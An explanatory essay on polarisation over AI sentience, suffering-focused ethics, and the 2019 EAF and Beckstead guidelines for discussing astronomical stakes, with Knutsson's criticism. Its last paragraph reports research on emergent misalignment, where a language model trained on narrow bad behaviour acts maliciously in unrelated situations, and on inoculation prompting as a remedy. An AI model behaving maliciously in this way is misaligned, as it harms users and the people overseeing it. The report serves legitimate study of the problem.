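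None of these questions is about what people might owe to AI. Someone can like AI because it is useful and see no reason to protect it, while someone else can fear AI companies partly because the companies might create minds and mistreat them.

The best series of surveys on that subject is the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported its 2021 and 2023 waves, which had 3,500 participants in total, and found more moral concern for AI welfare than they had expected. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports results from a third wave, conducted in November and December 2024. Of 1,099 adults chosen to represent the American population, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, 45% thought it didn't, and 38% were unsure. Support for banning the development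 of sentient AI was 66%, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021.

The researchers put the same questions to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. This second group was more liberal, and the published analysis estimates how much of each difference between the groups is due to politics. Those estimates imply that each step towards the conservative end of a five-point political scale went with about 0.16 of a point less support for treating sentient AI well, or roughly two-thirds of a point between "very liberal" and "very conservative". Average support was close to 4. Support for activism on behalf of sentient AI fell by a similar amount, while general moral concern for AI hardly varied with politics.

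This calculation is rough because it uses rounded averages and assumes that every step has the same effect. It also concerns ideology rather than party. But a difference of this size is more like a tilt than a division into two camps. The difference appears in what people would do for sentient AI, which is mostly what party politics deals with, and not in how much concern they express.

Pauketat and colleagues also found that their Prolific group included more vegetarians, vegans and non-religious people than their representative sample. A message that persuades such a group may not persuade the wider public. The error can also go the other way, since the Prolific group expressed less moral concern for AI than the representative sample.

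The largest recent majority on legal rights for AI comes from a poll for *AI Principles* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution about AI. The poll surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Seventy percent agreed that AI systems must not receive legal personhood "and should not be designed such that they would deserve personhood", 13% disagreed, and 17% were unsure. Most respondents in either party can't have opposed the statement, because even if everyone who disagreed had been a Democrat, they would have made up only about 36% of the Democrats in the sample.

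The figure overstates hostility to digital minds, because the statement combines two claims. Someone who wants to prevent digital suffering may agree that companies shouldn't build systems that deserve rights. The AIMS question about a ban is similarly ambiguous, because people can support a ban out of fear or compassion. Respondents also saw the personhood statement after many items about keeping humans in control, which may have encouraged them to agree.

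The website for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* breaks down responses to one question in the February poll by how people voted in 2024. Asked to choose between strong human control of AI and fast, lightly regulated development, 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's chose control. That is a 16-point gap, but large majorities of both groups favored control.

Age could matter as much as party. The AIMS analysis suggests older people express somewhat less concern for sentient AI, and people with more exposure to AI express more. If so, concern may grow as people who grew up talking to chatbots reach middle age. There is less evidence about religion and country. One expert in Caviola and Saad's survey thought belief in digital minds might be more common in Western countries than in China, and others expected some people to reject the idea on religious grounds.

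### Birch's warning and the experts' forecasts

Birch gave the best-known warning of serious social conflict over AI sentience in a 2024 interview with *The Guardian*, quoted by Undark (2025). He predicted "huge social ruptures" in which one side thinks the other is cruelly exploiting AI, and the other accuses the first of deluding itself. According to Futurism, he also expected "subcultures that view each other as making huge mistakes". The summary of a later interview, *What if AI becomes conscious?* (Birch, 2025), describes AI consciousness as a political question as well as a philosophical one. It suggests that calls to give AI systems legal protection might not be far off, because more people are forming social relationships with these systems.

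Birch describes subcultures, which need not correspond to parties. His scenario also depends on many people becoming convinced that AI systems are sentient, and experiments suggest that people are hard to convince. Caviola describes a study in which GPT-4 simulated suffering. Participants could earn more money by "harming" it, and when they did, it produced long descriptions of pain and pleas to stop. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 beforehand to 15.1 afterwards.

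In another study, Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine a video call in the year 2200 with a colleague named Emma, who seems entirely human but turns out to be an AI. Participants were told that all experts agreed that Emma had real feelings, yet 70% attributed more sentience to an ant than to her. Her ratings rose only slightly when participants imagined talking with her for a year, or imagined her with a robotic body or an exact digital copy of a human brain.

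These results count against a rapid mass conversion but are weaker evidence against Birch's warning. Participants spent a few minutes on an imaginary colleague or an experimental game, whereas some users talk to an AI companion for years. A conflict can also arise when one side is much smaller than the other. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 15% preferred a statement that AI should be allowed to become a companion to those who want one, and 73% preferred one saying that it should not replace human relationships. A minority of that size could be very active if its members felt that the law threatened someone they loved.

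Caviola and Saad's survey, which ran in February and March 2025, is the most detailed attempt to forecast public reactions. For these questions, experts had to assume that someone creates a digital mind by 2040 using machine learning, and then describe the situation ten years later. Their median estimates were:

- 60% of citizens in countries with digital minds will believe that such minds exist.
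- 50% will think that digital minds should have basic protection from harm.
- 30% will support civil rights for them, such as self-ownership.
- There is a 37.5% chance that their rights will be among the five most contentious issues in American politics.

The experts disagreed widely on the last question, with the middle half of their answers spanning almost 59 percentage points. The forecast is also conditional on digital minds existing, and the same experts gave a median 40% chance that they will by 2040. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 15% chance that digital minds will exist by then and become a top-five issue within the following decade. The true figure could be lower, because Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are important. It could also be higher, because a bitter dispute requires only that many people believe some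 systems are conscious.

The forecasts help explain why AI rights aren't yet a party issue. A party that endorsed legal personhood for AI today would offend most voters and please very few, so both parties have a reason to avoid it. If opinion on protection from harm approaches an even split, a party could gain supporters by taking either side. Protection could therefore become more partisan than personhood, even though it is the milder demand and more people support it. Caviola reports that a representative American survey in May 2024 already found the public divided on whether sentient AI would deserve protection.

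Experts were similarly unsure about relations between people working on AI safety and those who want to protect digital minds. On a scale from 1 (mostly conflict) to 7 (mostly synergy), the median answer was 4. Some pointed out that both groups need tools for understanding what happens inside AI systems. Others feared that describing the two causes as opposed would create conflict between their supporters.

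### Why polarisation could increase suffering

Polarisation is a particular concern in suffering-focused thinking. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann lists "polarisation and divergence of values" as one of four conditions that make astronomical suffering more likely. The others are advanced technology, a lack of effort to prevent such suffering, and inadequate security against people who want to cause harm. He thinks the factors make one another worse, so a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one.

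Baumann hopes that modest concern for suffering could achieve a lot, which is most plausible where political institutions try to take everyone's concerns into account. A small movement can't expect to win elections, so it depends on such institutions more than most movements do.

Baumann's first worry is that powerful factions might override other people's moral concerns, including efforts to prevent s-risks. This is plausible when one side controls the government and protecting digital minds is the other side's cause. But it could also happen without polarisation. If nearly everyone opposes protection, as large bipartisan majorities now oppose AI personhood, legislators can ignore the minority who support it.

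Polarisation also makes it harder to agree on measures against suffering that require little sacrifice. Suppose a rule against the cruellest uses of digital minds would make an indifferent majority 1 unit worse off, and the minority that wants the rule offers votes on another matter that are worth 3 units to the majority. The majority gains 2 units by accepting. But if it also dislikes the minority and counts any minority victory as a loss of h units, the deal is worth 3 − 1 − h to the majority, so it fails once h exceeds 2.

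In this example, the two sides can make a deal because their values differ, so each gives up something that matters less to it than to the other. Hostility prevents the deal. Researchers call disagreement over opinions ideological polarisation and hostility between groups affective polarisation. RIFS Potsdam (2026), a German research institute, uses this distinction to question whether polarisation is the main threat to democracy. Baumann's heading covers both kinds, though he acknowledges that people with different values may still tolerate each other, for example because of moral uncertainty. This part of his argument is strong for affective polarisation but weak for disagreement alone.

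**Escalating conflict.** Baumann also fears that fights between factions could lead to the worst outcomes. Caviola mentions the American Civil War as an extreme case of a moral dispute that escalated within one country, but thinks AI is unlikely to cause another, since disputes over abortion and the rights of women, gay people and animals have not caused widespread violence. The danger may be greater between states or between groups that control powerful AI. Caviola notes that the United States and China could adopt conflicting policies on how to treat AI, which would complicate cooperation.

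The last danger is that some people will come to want others to suffer, out of hatred, sadism or revenge for a real or alleged wrong. If one side loves digital minds, its enemies might torment them for that reason. Digital minds would be especially vulnerable because someone could copy a companion and mistreat the copies in private. An opponent who thinks they feel nothing would also lack the usual reluctance to hurt a victim. He would harm the people who care about digital minds even if he were right, and if he were wrong, he might also cause enormous suffering without realizing it.

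The most speculative part of the argument is that people might harm digital minds to spite those who value them. No survey has found people who want to do this. It would require hatred strong enough to motivate cruelty, and the people who feel it would need control over minds that can suffer. Baumann adds in a footnote that more compassion could increase deliberately caused suffering, for example through threats against altruists.

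The best reason for suffering-focused advocates to fear a partisan fight is that it could block compromise. This could begin without unusual malice, and long before anyone is able to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

### Could open dispute help?

An advocate might reply that a cause that avoids conflict can fail unnoticed. RIFS Potsdam calls ideological polarisation integral and even necessary, and a moral minority usually has to contradict the majority before anyone will listen. Neglect is also a danger for digital minds. In Caviola and Saad's survey, experts expected the typical citizen to greatly underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or benefit. Their median answer was 2 on a scale where 4 meant an accurate estimate. A public quarrel would at least draw attention to the question.

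The history of same-sex marriage in the United States supports this view. After Massachusetts began allowing such marriages in 2004, voters in eleven states approved constitutional amendments against them that November. Yet the share of Americans who told Gallup that same-sex marriages should be legally valid rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, and the Supreme Court legalized them nationwide in 2015. Democrats remained more supportive than Republicans throughout, but support grew in both parties. This doesn't prove that the dispute helped the reform, and opinion might have changed faster with less of it.

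Public attention does not always settle a moral issue, as abortion in the United States shows. Americans have argued about it for half a century, and the parties are much further apart on it than they were in the early 1970s. In Gallup's polls, about half the public thought abortion should be legal only under certain circumstances, both in 1975 and in the early 2020s. The Supreme Court established a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and abolished it in 2022.

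Accepting same-sex marriage required opponents to give up little of their own, and many of them discovered that a friend or relative was gay. The dispute over abortion is partly about whether a foetus has the same moral claims as a person, which personal contact can't settle. Abortion is probably the closer parallel to digital minds, because the dispute over digital minds is also about which beings count, and protecting them could cost companies and their customers a lot of money. But people can talk to an AI system, as they can't to a foetus, and some will feel that they know one well. Birch's two groups would disagree about whether that familiarity would persuade sceptics or only convince them that chatbots are good at imitation.

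## What did the 2019 communication guidelines ask of writers, and were they justified?

Well before the Palm Springs bombing, people who wrote about suffering worried that a reader might take their ideas as a reason for violence. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), whose research project became the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote guidelines for discussing bad futures in public. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism, wrote a companion set for people who mainly want to prevent human extinction. Both documents circulated privately until Simon Knutsson, a former researcher at EAF's research project, criticised them in public.

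| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | EAF staff write the first version of their guidelines |
| May | EAF hosts a research workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Beckstead invites some of the participants |
| 3 July | Beckstead makes the last update to his guidelines |
| July | Open Philanthropy awards EAF $1 million over two years, with Beckstead as one of two grant investigators |
| 18 July | Stefan Torges, co-executive director of EAF, sends both documents to Knutsson |
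| 10 September | EAF revises its guidelines |
| 16 October | Knutsson publishes his criticism |
| December | EAF releases both documents |

Open Philanthropy gives only the month of its award, so the public record doesn't show whether the grant came before or after Torges's message.

### What EAF asked of suffering-focused writers

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, warned about people who hold three beliefs at once, a combination they called NNT:

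- **Negative future.** On its current course, human civilisation will probably produce more disvalue than value.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism.** People should always maximise expected value from their own narrow perspective, even against common-sense rules and the views of most others.
- **Taking ideas seriously.** It is good to take one's explicit beliefs and goals literally and to look for creative, unconventional ways of pursuing them.

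Each belief is fairly harmless without the others. Someone who expects a bad future but respects other people's judgement may write gloomy essays or try to make the future better. Someone who takes ideas seriously and cares about malaria may give away half their income. A person who holds all three beliefs might decide that causing human extinction, or sabotaging those who try to prevent it, is worthwhile, and might ignore everyone who objected. EAF thought the combination greatly increased the risk of this, but didn't make it inevitable.

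EAF said it already discouraged naive unilateralism. It didn't want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which it considered a core part of effective altruism. It proposed instead to do less to promote the belief in a negative future.

The 2019 guidelines gave several reasons for their advice. Violence in the name of reducing suffering would violate other people's rights and values. Attempts to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire, and so might increase suffering. Suffering-focused researchers would lose donors, recruits and access to work on making advanced AI safe. Careful communication would build trust with people who wanted a long and flourishing future, so that the two groups could help each other.

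The guidelines covered everything a person published, from social media posts to scholarly articles, and made four recommendations:

- Minimise the chance that readers will contemplate causing extinction, generally by writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall.
- When discussing the more fundamental questions anyway, go beyond academic norms by including some of the best opposing arguments and, where appropriate, noting how widely effective altruists accept them.
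- Promote cooperation and compromise between people with different values.
- Use vivid descriptions of suffering only where they are integral to the point, and put them in context.

EAF asked writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader and to consider how others might garble an idea in retelling it. It considered texts especially risky if they praised efforts to increase extinction risk, drew attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggested methods. The September version links this passage to Knutsson's paper on the world destruction argument and to an essay by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, apparently as examples. Writers could still share such material privately with other researchers, and EAF said it had raised awareness of s-risks in this way.

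These requests would constrain some advocates much more than others. A charity that campaigns for morphine doesn't need to discuss whether the future will be good, and EAF suggested that phrases such as "everyone agrees suffering is bad" would be more cooperative and more convincing for such causes. The advice on vivid descriptions might be harder for the charity to follow, because donors need some idea of what untreated cancer pain is like, but EAF allowed descriptions that served the main point.

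A philosopher who defends a strongly suffering-focused view would find the advice much harder to follow. Whether the future will be bad overall depends partly on what will happen and partly on how much weight suffering gets. EAF noted that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive on empirical grounds. But a philosopher who gives suffering enough extra weight, or gives happiness none, will still call that future bad. She can't fully explain her ethics without mentioning that the future could be bad overall, so the advice restricts how she states her moral theory as well as what she forecasts.

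EAF wanted writers to "side with honesty" where honesty conflicted with cooperation. This protects them from having to say things they don't believe, but an author can be honest in every sentence and still leave out her main conclusion.

### The reasoning as an estimate

EAF gave no figures, but it argued in effect that the expected harm from a text is the number of readers multiplied by the share it leads to hold the whole NNT combination, the share of those people who act on it, and the average harm per act.

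The example below uses invented numbers to compare three ways of writing about the future. As in the earlier example of a campaign that might inspire violence, one violent act is assumed to harm the cause as much as losing 10,000 supporters.

| | Argues that the future will be bad | Discusses practical ways to reduce s-risks | Argues that the future will be bad, and also against acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
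| Readers | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Come to expect a bad future | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Of these, are naive unilateralists | 100 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 50 (1%) |
| Of these, take ideas seriously | 10 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Expected acts, if one in 1,000 acts | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Expected loss, in supporters | 100 | 20 | 50 |

The practical text's lower risk is worth as much as 80 supporters, so it is the better choice unless the pessimistic text persuades over 80 more people. If the pessimistic text also argues convincingly against acting alone, that threshold falls to 30. Halving the number of naive unilateralists reduces the danger as much as halving the number of pessimists, without suppressing anyone's view of the future. EAF asked writers to argue against unilateral action and to write less about pessimism. The case for the second request therefore depends on how much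 risk remains after writers have argued against unilateral action as well as they can.

The expected loss also depends on the number of readers. At the rates in the first column, a journal article with 500 readers has an expected loss of half a supporter, which is little reason to rewrite it. The estimate therefore supports caution in popular essays much more than in journal articles, although EAF asked for caution in both. A defender of the guidelines could answer that bloggers repeat academic arguments without their qualifications. Effective altruists are also more likely than most readers to take ideas seriously, so a text that circulates among them may be riskier per reader.

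The harm should include only readers whom the text itself turns into pessimists, since others might have become pessimists anyway through Schopenhauer or an efilist forum. If three-quarters of the 5,000 would have come to expect a bad future without reading the text, the loss in the first column falls from 100 supporters to 25.

The share of people who act violently and the harm they do are the least certain quantities. EAF wrote in 2019 that it knew of no specific instance of wrongful aggression. The 2025 bombing showed that a person with related beliefs could act on them, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. Measuring harm by lost supporters also leaves out the victims, who are the best reason to prevent violence.

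For people who value a flourishing future, the harm of an act could be vastly larger. Suppose a violent act has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the future of 10³⁵ happy beings in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of an s-risk. The 0.01 expected acts in the first column would then prevent 10²⁴ happy lives on average. This may help explain why longtermists cared so much about what a few suffering-focused writers published. But by the same reasoning, almost any text that slightly raised the chance of an attack would be wrong to publish. That could include even Toby Ord's essay against negative utilitarianism, because of its remark about violent means.

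### What Beckstead asked of longtermists

Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* mainly for effective altruism organisations that promote longtermism, the view that shaping the long-term future is a key moral priority. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The guidelines were endorsed by Open Philanthropy, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord and the researcher Carl Shulman also endorsed them.

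Beckstead asked these writers to acknowledge that the long-term future might turn out badly even if humanity survives, and might contain great suffering. He listed possible causes, including failures to align AI with human values, conflict between AI systems, and a single dominant power with poor principles. He also asked writers not to suggest that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, and to mention work that makes the future better as well as longer, such as preventing AI arms races.

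He also wanted them to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, for example that the existence of many flourishing future generations has high value and that future lives will have positive welfare on average.

Beckstead put the recommendation to discuss ways of reducing astronomical harms in bold, because it was especially important to EAF. It applied to writers who were comfortable with the subject, thought that discussing it could plausibly help, had an audience receptive to unusual ideas, and followed EAF's guidelines. He recommended four works on s-risks as background, and suggested that people writing a foundational work on longtermism ask someone at EAF for comments.

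Like EAF, he asked writers to highlight ideas that discourage extremism, including moral uncertainty and the unilateralist's curse. His rule for conflicts was slightly different from EAF's, as he told writers to side with "promoting the truth". He also warned them against treating ideas as more plausible than they believed them to be, or citing work that didn't deserve it. Promoting the truth requires more than honesty, because a writer can be honest while keeping quiet about an important conclusion.

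Both documents condemned violence in almost identical words. They drew a "bright line" around straightforward and severe violations of common-sense ethics that involve violence, and said that people who commit or advocate such acts were unwelcome in the community, whatever good they hoped to achieve. In Beckstead's examples, which EAF also used, the rule covers robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause. It doesn't cover stealing a laptop for the same cause, which is wrong but not violent, or the case of an animal activist who breaks into a farm and severely injures a guard in self-defence, which is not straightforward.

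This part of the guidelines is easy to defend because it applies to everyone, whatever their values, and condemns conduct that almost everybody condemns. The one difficulty is that both documents also asked people to report anyone "seriously considering or seriously discussing" such violence. They said that discussion would not be a reason to exclude someone, but a philosopher who takes R. N. Smart's imaginary ruler seriously might still wonder whether colleagues would report her. A clear exemption for hypothetical cases would have helped.

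### Knutsson's objections

Knutsson (2019), then a doctoral student at Stockholm University, published his criticism on his website as part of a longer essay about effective altruism. His main complaint was that funders and managers were privately influencing which moral ideas researchers discussed. He understood EAF's guidelines to be binding on people whom EAF employed or funded, but EAF was also encouraging independent scholars to follow them. He thought this went against the scientific ideal that people should be free to pursue ideas and test them against each other.

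The reading list added to Knutsson's suspicions. For opposing views and moral uncertainty, EAF suggested seven works whose named authors were Beckstead, Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord, Shulman, Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer. Five of the seven had written or endorsed the companion guidelines. EAF presented the works as examples and left the choice to writers. But the list encouraged suffering-focused authors to cite their critics, and Knutsson thought the people behind the companion guidelines stood to benefit.

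He also recalled that the July version of EAF's guidelines might have used stronger wording, such as asking writers to "strongly consider" certain references. He no longer had that version and EAF wouldn't give it to him, so he could quote only the September revision, which he believed EAF made after hearing his criticism.

Knutsson's evidence of pressure consists of a few specific incidents. On 26 July 2019 Torges asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The world destruction argument*, which a journal had recently accepted, and offered to help. Knutsson refused. The paper was already in copy-editing, and he told Torges that he reacted negatively to the question. Torges did not pursue it, and the paper kept its title.

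Knutsson accepts that anyone may suggest improvements to a paper, and says that another person's late suggestion didn't bother him. He objected to this one because Torges's organisation had just reached an understanding with an official of its funder, whose moral views the paper challenged. Torges may only have wanted to protect the cause from an alarming phrase. The experiments on trust partly support that concern, since people distrust those they think approve of killing, and some readers see only a title. But "the world destruction argument" accurately describes the objection the paper discusses, and a vaguer title would have made the paper harder for scholars to find.

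In another case, Knutsson told Torges about a philosophy professor's seminar, whose abstract said it was not unreasonable to believe that extinction would be good overall. Torges then contacted the professor, but Knutsson doesn't know what Torges said. Knutsson thought a warning to phrase things carefully would have been fine, but he worried about attempts to silence people or change their arguments.

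The third incident concerned a September EA Forum post that discussed the replacement argument against classical utilitarianism and quoted Knutsson's paper. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other co-executive director, told Knutsson that he had spoken to the poster beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. This is the clearest sign that the guidelines could affect open debate, because Vollmer might have discouraged discussion of a published argument over how it was presented.

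Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the only motive. Several people who endorsed Beckstead's document had promoted consequentialist ethics, which critics have long accused of permitting killing for the greater good. If moral theories can inspire murder, he argued, these people should have worried about their own writings too. He suspected they were more concerned about killings that would prevent a valuable future, and perhaps wanted to promote their own moral views over rival ones.

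The argument about consistency is good. Beckstead did tell longtermists to discourage extremism, but nobody asked them to avoid saying that the future could be enormously valuable, even though a naive unilateralist could do terrible things for the sake of such a future. The argument about motive is weaker. EAF was open about its concern for other people's hopes for the future, and listed preventing harm according to other people's values as a reason for its guidelines. People who fear extinction more than other disasters will also naturally pay more attention to ideas that might encourage it.

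Knutsson ascribed no malice to anyone at EAF, described Torges as a nice person who wanted to help those who suffer, and said he didn't have conclusive evidence for everything he raised. He reported that some readers found his points weak or thought he had behaved badly by writing as he did, while others called the conduct he described totally unacceptable. He also quoted a message in which Torges mentioned "GPI's reservations" about endorsing the guidelines, apparently meaning the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. If so, other academics also had doubts.

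### Did the grant depend on the guidelines?

Open Philanthropy, the funder, gave its own account in *Effective Altruism Foundation — Research and Operations* (2019), a short page about the award. It wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering but believed that speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise be counterproductive, so it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share.

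The page doesn't mention the guidelines, but they did much of what it describes. In its review of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation said that it had worked with Beckstead to develop the guidelines and that it expected its own set to increase major funders' interest in s-risks. It cited the Open Philanthropy grant as an example.

Knutsson says a conversation with an EAF manager gave him the impression that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also says someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding himself if he followed the guidelines.

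On 31 October Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, explicitly or implicitly, and whether Beckstead had tried to influence what EAF wrote. By his account, the communications officer replied that the organisation had nothing to add beyond the grant page, and gave the same answer to a more specific question. Knutsson asked Torges similar questions. Torges first said he couldn't share further information, and then that EAF wasn't interested in engaging with him on the issue. Knutsson did not publish the replies because neither correspondent had said whether he could. He also wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had received no answer by the end of that month.

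| Claim | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| EAF discouraged advocacy of future pessimism | The September text of its guidelines | Documented |
| Beckstead took part in developing the guidelines | EAF's review of the year, and its credit to him for the examples about violence | Documented, but not how far he shaped the passages on pessimism |
| Open Philanthropy wanted the grant to change EAF's approach | The grant page | Documented |
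| EAF expected the guidelines to attract funding | EAF's review of the year | Documented |
| The grant was conditional on the guidelines | Knutsson's impression from a conversation | Unconfirmed, and both organisations declined to answer |
| Beckstead used the grant to suppress rival moral views | Knutsson's inference from the circumstances | Speculative |

An award of $500,000 a year was worth about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000. An organisation in that position has a strong reason to consider its funder's wishes even if nobody writes them into a contract, so the lack of a proven condition matters less than it may seem. EAF would have had this reason even if Open Philanthropy had acted entirely properly, as funders are entitled to support the work they prefer.

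Some of the change also predates the grant. EAF said that people focused on s-risks and those focused on existential risks had collaborated little before 2018. Over several years it had sought comments from the wider community, and in response had moved from public moral advocacy towards research, which it considered more pressing anyway. This makes it less likely that the grant alone caused the change of policy. Money could still have had an influence, because a group that hopes for support from richer organisations can adapt to them long before any award.

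### EAF's reply and the argument about fairness

EAF presented the two documents as mutual concessions, in which suffering-focused writers would be more careful about pessimism and longtermists would take s-risks more seriously in return. In his message of 18 July, which Knutsson quotes, Torges admitted that EAF would do less to promote future pessimism and s-risks, but he thought public discussion would still improve because more widely read works would take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book on existential risk. Its May workshop had brought together 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

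These gains mattered for a small organisation. A paragraph on s-risks in a popular book may reach more people than a dozen essays on a specialist website. The trade also gave longtermists reasons to listen.

A reader who commented on EAF's review in December doubted that both sides were making equal concessions. Classical utilitarians already think that astronomical suffering would be terrible, so they give up little by mentioning it. But suffering-focused writers were to cite arguments against their own views and frame their arguments against opponents less strongly. The commenter asked whether Beckstead's document mentioned negative utilitarianism or other suffering-focused moral theories at all.

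EAF's representative replied that the document mentioned flawed futures and s-risks but did not give suffering-focused views as a concrete example. The representative added that both sets of guidelines asked writers to mention moral uncertainty and arguments that matter to the other side, while representing their own views honestly. The representative also said that balanced arguments would be more convincing to effective altruists, and that EAF's recent workshops and requests for comments had drawn more engagement than its earlier publications. The commenter still saw a difference in how each side dealt with the other's concerns, but accepted that the arrangement might be fair.

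A comparison of the two texts gives the commenter a good deal of support.

| | EAF's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All public communication, including scholarly work | Mainly organisations in effective altruism |
| Conclusion to avoid or qualify | That the future could be bad overall | That avoiding extinction guarantees a near-ideal future |
| Treatment of the other side's ethics | Include some of its best arguments and note how widely people accept them | Identify assumptions that the other side might reject |
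| Works by the other side | Suggested as references for readers | Suggested mainly as reading for the author |
| Rule for hard conflicts | Side with honesty | Side with promoting the truth |

Beckstead's request to identify disputed assumptions was more substantial than EAF's representative suggested, because the value of creating happy future people is one of the main points on which suffering-focused and classical views differ. But a longtermist can write "I assume that more flourishing lives are better" and keep nearly all of her argument, whereas a pessimist who removes her conclusion from an essay loses the essay's point. Beckstead asked his readers to stop implying that survival guarantees a good future, a claim few of them would defend on reflection, while EAF asked its readers not to argue for something that some of them sincerely believed.

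Unequal concessions can still make a fair trade if each side gets what it wants most. EAF's staff considered research on s-risks more important than advocacy of pessimism, so they gave up what they valued less. People whose priority was spreading suffering-focused ethics lost more, and they had not negotiated the deal. The commenter made a similar point and suggested that two organisations might be best, one for s-risk research and one for promoting suffering-focused views. The Center for Reducing Suffering, founded the following year, has a mission much like that of the second.

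EAF's representative wrote that most community members who commented on the guidelines had been in favour. In the same month, EAF conceded some of the procedural criticism and listed the guidelines among its mistakes of 2019. It said that it had not sought comments as systematically as it should have, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and that it should have published the full text sooner. Because EAF had chosen whom to ask, the favourable majority is weak evidence of wider support.

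### Were the guidelines justified?

EAF was entitled to set rules for its own staff, since an organisation that speaks in public has to decide what to say. Its concern about inspiring violence was sincere and reasonable. Writers on extinction do well to ask how a careless or distressed reader might misunderstand an essay, and telling such readers clearly that violence is wrong takes almost no effort.

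EAF's request is much harder to justify for university researchers. Readers of academic work assume that authors say what they think the arguments support. Suppose five optimists and five pessimists plan to write about the long-term future, but three of the pessimists decide to discuss practical measures instead. Students will find five optimistic papers and two pessimistic ones, and may conclude that most experts are optimists. EAF also asked pessimists who did write about the long-term future to mention, where appropriate, how widely the opposing arguments were accepted among effective altruists. That acceptance is poor evidence for the arguments when some of the people who reject them have agreed to keep quiet.

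Scholars routinely weigh the dangers of publication, for instance when a paper could help someone build a biological weapon, and a defender might cite this as a precedent. The cases differ because the claim that the future will contain more bad than good does not give readers a new ability, as a recipe for a pathogen does. The claim is dangerous only if the reader also rejects ordinary moral limits, and an author can argue for those limits in the same paper. Withholding the claim also makes it harder for others to find its mistakes, which matters especially to those who think pessimism is false.

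Keeping the guidelines private did the most avoidable damage. EAF feared for its reputation, but private guidelines that appeared in the same month as a large grant gave critics more reason for suspicion than public ones would have. Publishing them in March would have let people like Knutsson object before the understanding with Beckstead took shape. It would also have let readers take the writers' restraint into account when judging the resulting literature. There was a case for privacy, since a public list of beliefs that make people dangerous might attract the wrong readers, but EAF evidently didn't find it decisive, as it released the text nine months later.

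In the EA Forum exchange about the rules, the commenter asked whether EAF would discourage people from arguing that other causes deserve priority over preventing extinction. The representative thought such arguments seemed fine but had more doubts about advocating voluntary human extinction, because it might inspire riskier material. Much would depend on framing and context. By that standard, Matti Häyry's article would be a borderline case, although it insists on consent, which is the kind of safeguard EAF wanted.

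### Are they still in force?

EAF described the arrangement as an experiment and promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, adjusting or discontinuing them if necessary. It is unclear whether EAF did so or what it decided. By then Beckstead had already left the role at Open Philanthropy in which he had worked on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

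Even in 2019, EAF could enforce the rules only on its employees and, as Knutsson understood it, the people it funded. It could exclude people from its community for advocating violence, but independent writers who ignored the advice on pessimism risked nothing more definite than losing the goodwill of EAF and its funders.

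## What other precautions have suffering-focused organisations taken?

Besides adopting written rules, an organisation can avoid backfire by changing what it works on, deciding how to treat people who disagree with it, and choosing which of its beliefs to mention to strangers. The main suffering-focused groups have made different choices, all of which involved trade-offs.

### From persuasion to research

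EAF cut back its public moral advocacy after asking other groups for comments, although some of its campaigns that did not ask people to accept a theory about suffering were going well. In 2019, the year of its guidelines, a ballot initiative it had launched led the city of Zurich to raise its annual development cooperation budget from $3 million to $8 million. Sentience Politics, a group that began within EAF, had collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote on banning factory farming in Switzerland. Voters rejected the ban in 2022, but about 37% supported it.

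Its successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, has become mainly an AI research group. Gloor's old mission statement, *Our Mission*, described research on how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. The center's *About us* page now gives its goal as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI.

The center's recent publications reflect this, as none of those in the two reports described here is about whether suffering matters more than happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes work on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves maliciously in unrelated situations. The center's researchers also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model learns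 to behave badly only when asked. They then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists five more publications on AI personalities and a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

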